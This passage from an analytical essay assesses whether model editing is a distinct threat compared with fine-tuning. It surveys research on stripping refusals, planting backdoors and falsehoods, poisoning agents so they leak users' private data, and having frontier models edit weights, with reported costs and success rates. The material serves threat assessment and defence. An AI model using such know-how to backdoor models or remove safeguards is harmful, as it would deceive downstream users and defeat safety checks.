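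Data on what people build with uncensored models support the same conclusion. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that use or recommend one. New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025, but the acceleration began in mid-2025, before the editing tool was available. 10a Labs connects the acceleration to the growth of Ollama, a program that makes models easy to run locally. This evidence is only suggestive. The data cover only a few months after the tool's release, and developers may need longer to build on the new models. A language model classified the applications, labelling a quarter of them explicitly malicious, and nobody checked its classifications against human judgements.

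Model editing could do more harm where no uncensored copy would otherwise exist, for example with an obscure model or one that a company has adapted privately and then lost control of. It could also make an uncensored version available sooner after a model's release. The tool's creator told the Financial Times that he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. But a fine-tuning run that takes an hour or two would have produced an uncensored version on the same day.

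The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* covers an evaluation by the non-profit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks it received. Someone misusing that model would gain little from fine-tuning or editing it to remove refusals, at least for tasks of this kind.

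### Redirecting a model and teaching it

Removing refusals gives the user access to abilities that the model already has. If the user needs an ability that the model lacks, training has a clear advantage, because an edit mostly redirects what the model has already learned. ROME can write in a new answer because a short search finds one output vector, v, that makes the model give that answer. A skill like finding the mistake in a laboratory protocol has no such vector, because it requires a different answer for every protocol and usually several steps of reasoning. Training can improve performance on tasks like this because it adjusts the weights over many examples or attempts, and nobody has to work out the right internal change in advance.

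OpenAI has made the most thorough public attempt to measure what an attacker could gain by training a model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two open-weight models that OpenAI was about to release. They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, good training infrastructure and perhaps millions of dollars to spend on computing, but who could not have built such a model from scratch. They mainly used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward.

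In one run, Wallace and colleagues rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and with mild tuning the model kept its scores on general benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. In the other runs, they tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they combined the anti-refusal training with specialist questions, protocols containing deliberate errors and practice at browsing the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to recover hidden text.

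Fine-tuning substantially improved the model's scores on many biology tests. On one set of long-form questions about biological threats, the released model scored about 0% because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned model scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%. It was still worse than experts at debugging protocols. It beat OpenAI's closed model o3 by one point on a test of tacit laboratory knowledge but did worse than o3 on OpenAI's other biology tests. On four outside tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than the open-weight DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing.

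The cybersecurity training raised scores on professional-level challenges only slightly, within the margin of error. In five simulated networks, where the model had to chain together the steps of an attack, every model tested scored 0% without hints. Wallace and colleagues point out that gpt-oss had never refused the cybersecurity tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Browsing also helped little, and most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management, that the model's earlier training had already tried to correct. Supervised training on successful solutions and several ways of sampling more attempts each gained at most four percentage points.

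OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach "High" capability in either field, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). In biology, High would mean giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. Wallace and colleagues judged the marginal risk of release to be small but warned that their measurements were noisy and their training data limited. They did not fine-tune the rival open models for harm, so the comparison probably understates what attackers could already do with them. The conclusion that the model was not capable enough to be dangerous also dates from August 2025 and may not apply to current models. In the SaferAI evaluation, GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks.

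Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the anti-refusal training and the browsing tool. An edit could plausibly remove refusals, but it could not provide practice at browsing. Fine-tuning therefore gave the attacker something that editing could not, but the benefit was modest on this model, and few people who misuse models have a million dollars to spend on it. The rest can remove a model's refusals with either technique or download a model that already lacks them.

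### Poisoned fine-tuning and the malicious distributor

A malicious distributor can also plant a backdoor by fine-tuning, and it does not seem to take much data. Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* describes how Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University, fine-tuned an open-weight model in 2026 to write code that would let attackers run commands on someone else's machine. She needed ten poisoned examples, about an hour and less than $100. Trodet's hypothetical attacker also wanted a model that produced insecure code, but turned to editing because he could not afford a large fine-tuning run. One demonstration is weak evidence about how reliable fine-tuning is or what else it changes in the model, but the low cost makes the attacker's reason for avoiding it hard to accept.

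*Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) provides much better measurements for models that act as agents by calling tools or navigating websites. In their experiments, the trigger made the agent send the user's private information to a server the attacker controlled. They tested customer-service tasks from the τ-Bench benchmark and web tasks from WebArena, and recorded how often the attack succeeded and how often the agent completed its ordinary work.

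Researchers mixed poisoned examples into about 4,000 clean ones from τ-Bench's retail tasks and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the result. With 40 poisoned examples the attack never succeeded, with 80 it succeeded about 1% of the time, and with 100 it succeeded 97% of the time. On WebArena, it succeeded 99% of the time with 454 poisoned examples, 1% of the training set. Larger models did not prevent the attack. When 5% of the retail data was poisoned, it succeeded more than 99% of the time on Qwen models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, but only 47% of the time on the 3-billion-parameter version. In the main experiments, the poisoned agents completed their ordinary tasks about as often as agents trained on clean data.

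Boisvert and colleagues also tested the malicious distributor's situation by fine-tuning a poisoned model on clean data, as an unsuspecting customer might. The attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time on τ-Bench and every time on WebArena. They also tried a defence that detects unusual activity along the directions in which fine-tuning has changed the weights. It caught all of the malicious behaviour but also flagged 97% of harmless τ-Bench tasks and 100% of harmless WebArena ones. They attribute these false alarms to calibration data that differed from the test tasks, so a defender with better calibration data might get fewer of them.

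In another version of the attack, the attacker plants instructions in a web page or a tool's output and never touches the weights or the training set. A stronger model follows the instructions while collecting examples, and a developer trains a smaller agent on those examples. Without this training, the planted instructions worked on the smaller agent 17% of the time on τ-Bench and 41% on WebArena. After it, they worked 100% and 92% of the time. This attacker, who corresponds to the last row of the invented example, can't use editing because he has no access to the weights.

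Editing is also less reliable on some of the models that a distributor would most like to alter. *DualEdit* reports that editing-based backdoors are often unstable in safety-trained models, which may begin to comply and then go back to refusing, and it proposes a method to correct this. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared attacks under the same conditions and found that weight-editing attacks that worked on earlier models were less effective on modern open ones. If these findings hold, E is lower than the original demonstrations suggest. Better editing methods may raise it again, but a distributor who can fine-tune doesn't need to wait for them.

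### Why the distributor might still prefer an edit

The best reply from those who see editing as a distinct threat is that this attacker must also avoid side effects, as the threat model of Mao and colleagues requires. Li and colleagues found, as Qi and colleagues had in 2023, that fine-tuning on entirely benign examples could compromise the safety behaviour of instruction-tuned models. If the model the attacker distributes starts answering harmful questions, it may fail a routine safety test.

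An attacker who fine-tunes a model can reduce side effects by adding ordinary examples to the training data. Grimes and colleagues count this as a drawback of fine-tuning, because the attacker needs benign data to keep the behaviour from appearing without the trigger. This adds little work for someone who is training a useful agent anyway, since he already has thousands of clean examples and a legitimate reason for the changed weights. It is harder for someone who wants to republish a well-known model with one fact altered and everything else the same. He would have to assemble data that preserve the rest of the model's behaviour, and would have no comparable explanation for widespread changes to its weights.

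The choice of trigger can also matter. A distributor might want a long random string that users wouldn't type by accident and testers wouldn't guess. Boisvert and colleagues found that such strings were hard to teach by fine-tuning. With 5% of the web data poisoned, a random-looking trigger of 100 tokens worked 8.4% of the time, compared with 98.2% for ordinary text of the same length. Raising the share of poisoned data to 25% increased the random trigger's success rate to 59%, but the agent's success at ordinary tasks fell from 21.6% to 11.4%. An editor that computes the trigger's key directly, as Sutton and colleagues do, might avoid this trade-off, but Boisvert and colleagues did not test one.

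The poisoned agents' normal task scores also don't rule out smaller side effects. The retail test has 115 tasks and margins of error of around two and a half percentage points, so it can show that a poisoned agent still handles orders and refunds, but not that its knowledge is intact. A distributor who wants to plant a falsehood about one physicist needs to know whether the model now also gets facts about other physicists wrong, and neither agent benchmark measures that.

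## Whether editing is cheaper in compute, data and skill

Efficiency is the easiest of editing's claimed advantages to check, because researchers have timed most of the popular methods. Youssef and colleagues report that changing one fact takes thousands of examples with full fine-tuning, hundreds with LoRA, and one with ROME, MEMIT or MEND (which uses a hypernetwork). They also report that MEND can edit ten facts in LLaMA-7B in under 7 seconds, while MEMIT needs almost 170, and conclude that editing takes far fewer resources than other ways of updating a model.

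The example counts for editing and fine-tuning are for different jobs. People usually train a LoRA on hundreds of examples to adapt a model to a whole task, but they can also fine-tune on a single statement. "Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT", the paper that introduced ROME, did this as a baseline, and the model learned the new fact every time but lost many neighbouring ones. The extra examples mostly improve precision, so an attacker who doesn't need precision can leave them out.

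### Seconds per fact and hours of preparation

*EasyEdit* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the editing library of that name, gives times for editing but not for fine-tuning, so it can't show that editing is faster. In *Editing Large Language Models* (2023), ten edits to GPT-J took 36 seconds by fine-tuning a single layer, compared with 147 seconds for ROME and 143 for MEMIT. *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing* (2023) also reports that fine-tuning was faster. Making 1,000 edits to LLaMA-2-7B took about one hour by fine-tuning and about six by ROME or MEMIT, though fine-tuning needed more memory, about 60 gigabytes against just over 40. Editing does not seem to have become much faster since. In *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2026), ten MEMIT edits to LLaMA3-8B took 183 seconds.

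The search for the value v makes locate-then-edit methods slow. Youssef and colleagues mark ROME and MEMIT as needing no training, and the weights do stay fixed during the search. But according to Meng and colleagues, MEMIT takes 25 steps of gradient descent for each fact on GPT-J, and each step runs the model forwards and backwards, as training would. Meng and colleagues needed 6.5 hours to find the values for 10,000 facts and 0.9 hours to insert them, or about 2.7 seconds per fact. That is a good rate for someone with thousands of facts to change, but few attackers would want to change so many.

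These comparisons may understate how long fine-tuning takes to work as reliably as editing. In EasyEdit's tests, LLaMA-2-7B gave the new answer only 57% of the time after one layer was fine-tuned with a limit on how far the weights could move, compared with 92% after editing with ROME. Still, the published timings give little support to the claim that editing is faster.

They also leave out preparation. MEND can't edit anything until its hypernetwork is trained, which took over 7 hours and more than 60 gigabytes of memory in *Editing Large Language Models*. ROME and MEMIT need the matrix C, which is estimated by running a large sample of Wikipedia text through the model. *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation* (Gupta, Lu and colleagues, 2025) puts the sample at 44 million tokens. On one Nvidia A6000 GPU, this step took about 8 hours for each edited layer of Llama-2-7B, and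 about 40 hours for all the layers that MEMIT edits.

| Editor | Ten facts in LLaMA-7B | GPU memory while editing | Preparation, once per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEND | 6 seconds | 46 GB | Over 7 hours to train the hypernetwork |
| ROME | 188 seconds | 31 GB | About 8 hours for one layer's statistics |
| MEMIT | 169 seconds | 33 GB | About 40 hours for several layers' statistics |

The preparation times come from different machines and, in some cases, slightly different models, so the rows give only a rough idea of the totals. Even so, they show that MEND's editing time of 6 seconds would attract few attackers, because someone who wanted to plant ten falsehoods would need seven hours of training to save less than three minutes of editing.

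Most of the work on the statistics is unnecessary. The ROME and MEMIT formulas invert a square matrix with one row for each entry of a key, which requires at least that many independent keys in the sample. For GPT-J the minimum is roughly 16,000 tokens instead of 44 million. Editing worked less well at that minimum, but with ten times as many tokens, Gupta and colleagues got nearly the original scores on all three models they tested. For Llama-2-7B that is about 0.25% of the original sample, so the time per layer should fall from 8 hours to a little over a minute. They did not test whether the smaller sample does more damage to the model's general abilities, which would matter to a malicious distributor.

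This saving matters most to an attacker who has only brief access to private weights. Anyone can take as long as they need to compute the statistics for a public model, or download them if somebody has shared them. An employee with an hour's access to a private model has to compute them within that hour, which would be impossible at eight hours per layer.

### BadEdit and its fine-tuning baselines

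*BadEdit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) contains the best-known comparison of the resources needed to plant a backdoor. The attacker is a malicious distributor who plants a backdoor for a particular task, such as judging whether a film review is positive. The backdoor is meant to make the model call a review negative when a rare word appears in it.

A single key is enough to edit one fact, but a backdoor needs several because the internal vector for the trigger word changes with the text around it. BadEdit takes 15 examples with the trigger inserted and computes a key and a value from each. It does the same for clean versions of the examples, to protect the model's normal performance on the task, and adds the two changes together. BadEdit makes the edits in three consecutive layers, in several small batches because inserting everything at once made the backdoor less reliable.

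Inserting a backdoor into GPT-2 XL by editing took 120 seconds and 10.4 gigabytes of GPU memory, and the backdoor worked on every triggered review. On GPT-J, editing took 380 seconds and 31.6 gigabytes. Fine-tuning all of GPT-2 XL on a poisoned data set took 7,780 seconds and 60 gigabytes, and had about the same success rate. On GPT-2 XL, editing was therefore about 65 times faster than fine-tuning, and it needed about 4,500 times fewer examples.

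The ratios depend on a fine-tuning baseline that used all 67,349 reviews in a public training set, half of them poisoned. An earlier experiment in the same paper shows how much smaller a fine-tuning attack can be:

| Reviews used to fine-tune GPT-2 XL | Attack success rate | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 73.7% | 200 seconds |
| 150 | 89.5% | 12 minutes |
| 1,500 | 97.4% | 30 minutes |
| 67,349 | 99.4% | 2.2 hours |

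Fine-tuning on the same 15 reviews took only 80 seconds longer than editing, but it was clearly less reliable. With 1,500 reviews, fine-tuning took half an hour and nearly matched BadEdit. Li and colleagues regard the need for larger data sets as a serious obstacle, but a chatbot can write 1,500 short reviews, and they themselves suggest that an attacker could have ChatGPT write the 15 examples.

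Both of BadEdit's main comparisons gave fine-tuning an unfair budget, with either too few examples to learn the backdoor reliably or far more than it needed. The baselines also left out LoRA, which was already the standard way to fine-tune with little compute. Every fine-tuned version of GPT-2 XL in the table did much worse on an unrelated question-answering test, and adding data did not help. This result favours BadEdit, but it is evidence of greater precision, not of lower compute or data requirements.

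BadEdit's 120 seconds also exclude the time needed to compute the activation statistics, which Li and colleagues took ready-made from the MEMIT researchers. Based on Gupta and colleagues' timings, computing them for three layers would have taken about 4.5 hours for GPT-2 XL and 18 hours for GPT-J. Gupta and colleagues used a slower GPU, but even allowing for that, the computation would probably have taken longer than fine-tuning on the full data set, which took 2.2 and 4.5 hours respectively. The shortcut that avoids this long computation appeared only in 2025.

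### The price of a small LoRA run

A rough calculation shows how little computing a small LoRA run needs. Running text through a model takes about two arithmetic operations per weight for each token, and passing the error signal back takes about two more. LoRA mostly avoids the third part of the usual cost, which is computing a gradient for every weight. Suppose an attacker trains a LoRA for an 8-billion-parameter model on 1,000 examples of 200 tokens each and goes through them three times. That is 600,000 tokens, and the total is

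4 × 8 billion × 600,000 ≈ 1.9 × 10¹⁶ operations

An Nvidia A100 running at a third of its rated speed performs about 10¹⁴ operations a second, so the run would take a little over three minutes. If the GPU costs $4 an hour to rent, the attacker pays about 20 cents. BadEdit took over six minutes to edit the somewhat smaller GPT-J on the same type of GPU.

Real runs usually take longer than the estimate. The attacker has to load the model, perhaps train on longer texts, and test the result, and may have to start again. The harmful fine-tuning runs in *Token Buncher* and Katie Paxton-Fear's poisoning of a coding model each took roughly one to two hours and cost less than $100. The estimate also doesn't show that 1,000 examples would be enough for every backdoor, but even with ten times as many, the estimated cost would still be about $2.

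Collecting the activation statistics over 44 million tokens takes about 37 times as much compute as this whole LoRA run, even though it requires only the forward pass. With the reduced sample, collecting them for one layer of a model this size takes roughly a tenth as much compute as the LoRA run.

Editing's lower memory use was a stronger argument for it before LoRA, when fine-tuning even a 7-billion-parameter model could need a data-centre GPU. *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (Wang, Lu and Li, 2026) reports a LoRA run that planted a backdoor in a half-billion-parameter Qwen model. Its memory use peaked at 13.4 GiB, which fits on a 16-gigabyte consumer graphics card. Full fine-tuning of the same model peaked at 11.6 GiB, so these figures probably depend more on settings such as batch size than on the technique.

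This difference seems unlikely to stop an attacker. Someone who plans to publish a doctored model must also invent a plausible reason for people to download it, write a description and wait for users, so an hour of training adds little to the work. The difference could matter to someone producing hundreds of variants, each with a different falsehood, or to the employee with brief access.

### General-purpose models that write weights

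A blog post from November 2026 suggested that attackers might not need an editing algorithm. The post, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, is by Rikiya Takehi, Jayden Teoh, Alex Zhang and Omar Khattab, part of a team at MIT, and Root.cz's *AI už dokáže upravovat neuronové sítě bez jejich přetrénování* dates it to 2 November. In weight-space programming, a general-purpose language model reads a network's weights and changes them directly to match a plain-language description, without gradient descent. Takehi and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra repair a small open-weight model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, and Qwen's score on a mathematics test rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

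Astra edited a small model by changing 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the total. *«Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей»* (2026), a report on the Russian site iXBT, explains that the model had been getting stuck in repetitive reasoning, so 93% of its answers ran into the length limit. Astra traced the repetition to a direction in two layers and corrected it, which cut the share to 33%. The edit let the model finish its answers but did not teach it mathematics. When the team tried the same approach on Gemma 3 270M, which rarely got stuck, the scores did not improve significantly.

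The repair was not cheap either. Astra could run code and test its ideas on practice problems, and the successful session lasted about 20.3 hours, according to the Russian business magazine Инк. A frontier model session that long almost certainly costs more than a small LoRA run. The case for using this technique as an attack therefore depends on it requiring less skill, not less compute, since the attacker only has to describe what he wants.

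Wang and colleagues tested whether that works for backdoors. They gave five models the weights of a target network and a written description of the backdoor, and asked them to return modified weights. The models could not run the target, compute gradients or see any examples from the task, though they could look at the language model's vocabulary. They got no feedback on whether an edit had worked.

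The easiest target was a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The attack aimed to make it output zero whenever a white patch appeared in the corner of the image. For ResNet-18, an image classifier with 11 million parameters, a similar patch was meant to make it classify any image as an aeroplane. The only language model was Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, which Wang and colleagues had fine-tuned to sort news articles into four categories. The attack aimed to make it label an article as Sports whenever a particular word followed the text. Each table cell gives the attack success rate and then the accuracy on normal inputs.

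| Editor | Digits (accuracy before: 95.0%) | ResNet-18 (before: 92.0%) | Qwen (before: 94.8%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% / 95.0% | 100% / 90.5% | 100% / 94.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% / 95.0% | 100% / 83.5% | 0.9% / 94.5% |
| Kimi-V3 | 100% / 95.0% | 100% / 85.8% | 0.9% / 80.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% / 95.0% | 100% / 69.5% | 3.5% / 75.5% |
| Tencent Hy4 | 100% / 95.0% | 1.3% / 91.6% | 1.0% / 94.8% |

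Every editor could plant a backdoor in the digit network, and Astra needed to change only six numbers to do it. The other four essentially failed on the language model, Qwen, and two of them also damaged its normal performance. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tested several models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, on up to 42 weight-editing tasks, and similarly concluded that frontier agents can read small networks and write working ones but cannot yet patch language models. Astra's result on Qwen is so far an exception.

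Wang and colleagues also planted the Qwen backdoor by training on poisoned articles, once with full fine-tuning and once with LoRA. Both versions reached a 100% attack success rate, as did all three versions that Astra edited. The edits changed between 0.02% and 0.11% of the weights, while full fine-tuning changed 99.8% and LoRA changed 96.7%, measured after merging it into the model. Wang and colleagues warn against treating these figures as a measure of the resources required, and they did not compare how much compute editing and training used. They report GPU memory only for the training runs, because the editing took place inside models whose resource use they could not measure.

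The study also cannot show how often a request succeeds or how often an editor refuses, because Wang and colleagues did not have complete records of every attempt. Their results describe only the edited models that came back. An attacker who succeeded once in twenty tries would pay twenty times as much, and he would have to run the models himself to find out which attempt had worked. All three target models are also small and were used only to choose a label. Qwen can write text, but it counted as fooled when it gave Sports the highest probability of four options. Making a large model write insecure code whenever a trigger appears is a much harder request, and this experiment provides little evidence about it.

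Other early studies disagree about how much the technique can do. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026), editors received sixteen examples of a task and could run the target model up to fifty times. They matched fine-tuning, but partly because of what they already knew about the tasks. Without that knowledge they did worse, and one fell behind fine-tuning once the researchers counted its unfinished runs. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) cautions that an edit which raises a test score may come from search rather than understanding. This matters little for security, since an attacker can use an edit found by trial and error, but it affects the cost, because a search needs many runs of the target and possibly many hours of an expensive model.

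### Skill, libraries and agents

Editing takes little programming skill. The example in the EasyEdit paper is about a dozen lines of code. The user picks a method, types a question and the answer the model should give, and gets back an edited model. The EasyEdit library includes tutorials for beginners and hides the mathematics because its developers considered the methods too complex to expose directly.

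But fine-tuning has libraries too, such as Hugging Face's PEFT, and many more people use them, so a beginner can find more tutorials and help. Editing also tends to need settings chosen for each model, especially which layer to edit, which matters less when a LoRA is applied to every layer. BadEdit shows how much such settings can affect results. With one three-word phrase as the trigger, its attack never succeeded on a fact-completion task when the researchers inserted the data in two batches, but succeeded 97% of the time with five. Someone who doesn't understand the method would not know to change the number of batches.

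Editing might save a novice the most effort in preparing data. An edit needs only one false statement, which takes a minute to write, while a training set for fine-tuning has to cover rewordings of the question and include ordinary examples to keep the rest of the model intact. But language models can write both the rewordings and the ordinary examples on request, which makes the training set easier to prepare.

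An AI agent that can write and run code could use either technique. A fairly ordinary coding model can probably handle fine-tuning by following one of the many public examples. Weight-space programming requires the agent to solve a research problem, and only one of the five models that Wang and colleagues tested solved it for a language model, though an agent could instead run EasyEdit. Nobody seems to have run the most direct test of whether automation favours editing, which would be to give the same agents the same backdoor to plant and let them choose the method. The results so far don't settle the question, but they suggest that most agents would do better with a LoRA.

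Agents may matter more for inventing editing methods than for carrying them out. Wang and colleagues note that a coding agent helped find the central idea behind Lazarus, a Microsoft Research backdoor that reprograms dormant neurons. In *WeightCode* (2026), a language model writes a program that computes an edit from a network's weights and activations. The same program can be run on another network to compute a different edit suited to it. The researchers used this method to add useful capabilities, but a similar program for backdoors would need a skilled author only once, and everyone else could run it. The free tool for removing refusals spread in much the same way, even though fine-tuning was already cheap.

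For anyone who can run the target model, automation seems more likely to close the skill gap between editing and fine-tuning than to widen it, because an agent that can edit the model for them can also fine-tune it. Automation could widen the gap for an attacker who can overwrite a file of weights but cannot run or train the model, such as an intruder on a company's storage server. Astra planted its backdoors under roughly those conditions. If that result holds for large language models, such an attacker could plant a backdoor by editing even though they have no means of fine-tuning the model.

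## Whether editing is more precise than fine-tuning

Lower cost does little to distinguish editing from fine-tuning, so the case for a separate threat depends more on the claim that editing can change one answer without affecting others, while fine-tuning can't. Most studies test only whether editing can do this. Testing whether fine-tuning can do it too requires making the same change with both techniques and setting up the fine-tuning as a competent attacker would, which few researchers have done.

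### Common and rare falsehoods

Chen, Huang and colleagues ran the best-known test of editing as a way to plant falsehoods. Their study first circulated in 2024 and appeared at the AI conference AAAI in March 2026. They bypassed a language model's safeguards to make it write false statements, then had people and GPT-4 check the statements. Some, such as "Vaccines contain microchips", contradict common knowledge. Others, such as "Osteoblasts impede myelination", use specialist terms from medicine, chemistry and other sciences.

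They planted the statements with ROME, by fine-tuning a single layer, and by putting the falsehood in the prompt. The prompt method generally worked best, but it does not change the weights. They tested five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters with a standard question about each falsehood, a rewording, and a question that gave the subject another name ("What do immunizations contain?"). These are the shares of questions that got the false answer, averaged over the five models:

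| Question | Common, ROME | Common, fine-tuning | Rare, ROME | Rare, fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 74% | 60% | 65% | 51% |
| Reworded | 49% | 45% | 48% | 37% |
| Subject under another name | 50% | 49% | 16% | 32% |

ROME was more reliable on average, but the results varied widely between models. With common falsehoods, the two techniques performed nearly equally on Llama-3-8B (90% for ROME and 88% for fine-tuning). ROME did much better than fine-tuning on one version of Mistral-7B (73% to 35%) but much worse on Alpaca-7B (45% to 78%). Rare falsehoods planted with ROME seldom carried over when the subject was called by another name, probably because ROME computes its key from the words that name the subject, and an unfamiliar synonym produces a different key.

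Chen and colleagues then checked whether planting one falsehood had damaged Llama-3-8B's general knowledge and reasoning. On BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, the unedited model scored 62.4%, compared with 61.1% after ROME and 62.0% after fine-tuning. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the score fell from 35.8% to 35.2% with either technique. Scores on a test of drawing inferences from text hardly changed. Chen and colleagues conclude that editing attacks are highly stealthy, but they count fine-tuning as an editing method, and it did as well as ROME on these tests. The results are good evidence that planting one falsehood need not damage a model, but they give no reason to think that editing is more precise than fine-tuning.

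The checks were also not very sensitive. The unedited model scored 99.6% on GSM8K, a set of math problems on which other researchers measured about 74% for the slightly newer Llama-3.1-8B. Chen and colleagues must have used a much easier version or scored it differently, and a test that a model almost always passes can miss small losses. None of the four tests covered facts close to the planted one, where we would expect the damage from ROME's formula.

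### One sentence that changes many answers

The same study contains some of the best evidence against editing's precision. Chen and colleagues planted single stereotyped sentences, such as the claim that poor performers in maths are female. On Llama-3-8B, ROME and fine-tuning both raised the share of answers that matched the planted sentence from 44% to 92% for gender and from 15% to 100% for race.

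They then asked the altered models questions from BBQ, a public test of social bias. The text of these questions does not give enough information to answer them. In one, a man and a woman are late for a board meeting, and the model has to give the secretary's gender. Any answer other than "unknown" or its equivalent counts as biased. After they used ROME to insert one sentence about gender into Llama-3-8B, the model gave more biased answers about race, religion and sexual orientation as well as gender.

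Fine-tuning also spread bias, and less predictably. Chen and colleagues planted five different sentences about gender, one at a time, and measured bias about race after each. The standard deviation of the bias score was 11.6 percentage points with ROME and 21.8 with fine-tuning. Five sentences are a small sample, but if the difference is real, it slightly favours editing. With both techniques, planting a sentence about gender also affected bias about race. This side effect is a danger for a distributor who wants to hide one sentence, because anyone who runs a public bias test might notice it.

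In EditRisk-Bench, the 2026 benchmark for malicious editing, Mao and colleagues appear to report the same measurements as Chen and colleagues for biased edits on Llama-3-8B. The scores on the same four tests of general ability match to two decimal places, including the margins of error, so they shouldn't count as independent support for the claim that such edits do little damage.

Editing did much worse when Mao and colleagues tested it on unrelated facts. Across Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, ROME preserved 41% to 50% of the answers that should have stayed the same, and MEMIT preserved 37% to 44%. A model can therefore keep its scores on broad benchmarks while many of its individual answers change. Mao and colleagues did not run fine-tuning on this test, so we can't tell from it whether editing or fine-tuning does more damage.

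### Why fine-tuning did badly as an editor

Editing researchers have long used fine-tuning as a baseline for new methods, and it usually did badly. The fine-tuned models forgot earlier facts as they learned later ones, and their general abilities got worse. In *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (ICLR 2026), Yang and colleagues examined the code behind these baselines and found that it trained models in an unusual way.

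Ordinary fine-tuning goes through the whole data set several times. The editing baselines instead trained on the first fact until the model had memorised it, moved on to the second, and never went back. Yang and colleagues call this depth-first training. They split 1,000 facts into five groups and tracked Llama-3-8B's accuracy on each group during training. After depth-first training, the model gave the new answer for only about half of the first group, compared with 96% of the last. When they trained on all the facts in repeated passes, accuracy on every group ended between 97% and 99%.

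The change greatly improved some of the baselines. On 1,000 zsRE questions, one common form of fine-tuning rose from 75% to 99.7%, and a variant of LoRA rose from 4% to 90.5%. Two other methods still failed almost completely, one because it trained on only the last token of the answer and the other because it restricted the trainable weights too tightly.

Repeated passes did not fully protect the model's general abilities. The old baselines also updated the weights after every example, so each step followed the quirks of one question. Yang and colleagues returned to the usual mini-batches, which average the gradient over several examples at each step, and general ability improved substantially. But larger batches made the model somewhat worse at recognising reworded questions.

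Yang and colleagues also looked for the best place to train. They tried 160 combinations of layer and component in Llama-3-8B, and the model could learn the facts almost anywhere, which raises doubts about whether locate-then-edit methods need to find a special location. The location did affect side effects. Training the whole model or several layers did so much damage that they dropped both options, while training a single down-projection matrix in a later layer generally did little harm. For Llama-3-8B they chose the one in layer 22. The repaired method, LocFT-BF, is still fine-tuning, but in that model it changes one matrix of the same kind that ROME changes.

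The next table gives results after 3,000 zsRE edits. The first number in each cell is the percentage of edits that worked, and the second is the average score on five general tests, including mathematics, translation and factual questions.

| Method | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | – / 57.3 | – / 44.8 | – / 58.5 |
| MEMIT | 26.2 / 25.7 | 24.3 / 18.1 | 39.6 / 47.9 |
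| AlphaEdit | 64.5 / 54.7 | 3.3 / 15.1 | 2.7 / 16.3 |
| Repaired fine-tuning | 99.0 / 57.0 | 98.9 / 42.7 | 98.9 / 59.1 |

Fine-tuning also worked well at much larger scales. Yang and colleagues used it to make 100,000 edits to Qwen2.5-72B. Of these, 99.8% worked, and the model's average score on the general tests fell only from 64.8 to 62.5. On smaller models, the two strongest rival editing methods sharply reduced general ability after 20,000 edits.

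Reworded questions remained a weakness, and the 72-billion-parameter model gave the new answer to 57.6% of them. On CounterFact, where the test puts irrelevant text before the question, the repaired method scored 12% on Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 41% for MEMIT. MEMIT and AlphaEdit put random text before the prompt when they compute an edit. When Yang and colleagues added similar text to the fine-tuning data, their method overtook both.

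*Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning* (2024) reached a similar conclusion earlier, with a simpler fix to fine-tuning. It reports that fine-tuning with two small changes, one of which was to train only on the words of the new answer, matched or beat specialised editors when there were many facts to insert. For one fact at a time, it claims only that the modified fine-tuning did "respectably".

### What the repair does for an attacker with one falsehood

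These results undermine Youssef and colleagues' general claim that fine-tuning tends to overfit and erase other knowledge. For an attacker who wants to insert thousands of false facts, fine-tuning now looks more precise than editing, as well as more reliable.

These repairs help less when the attacker wants to insert a single falsehood. With only one example in the data set, depth-first and ordinary training are the same procedure, and there is nothing to average in a batch. The attacker benefits only if he adds other examples, which takes some extra work.

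The main tests also measured general ability, not whether neighbouring facts changed. Editing's best result on neighbouring facts is still Meng and colleagues' comparison with fine-tuning on GPT-J. They fine-tuned on the false statement alone, so the comparison shows little about what a careful attacker could achieve with fine-tuning.

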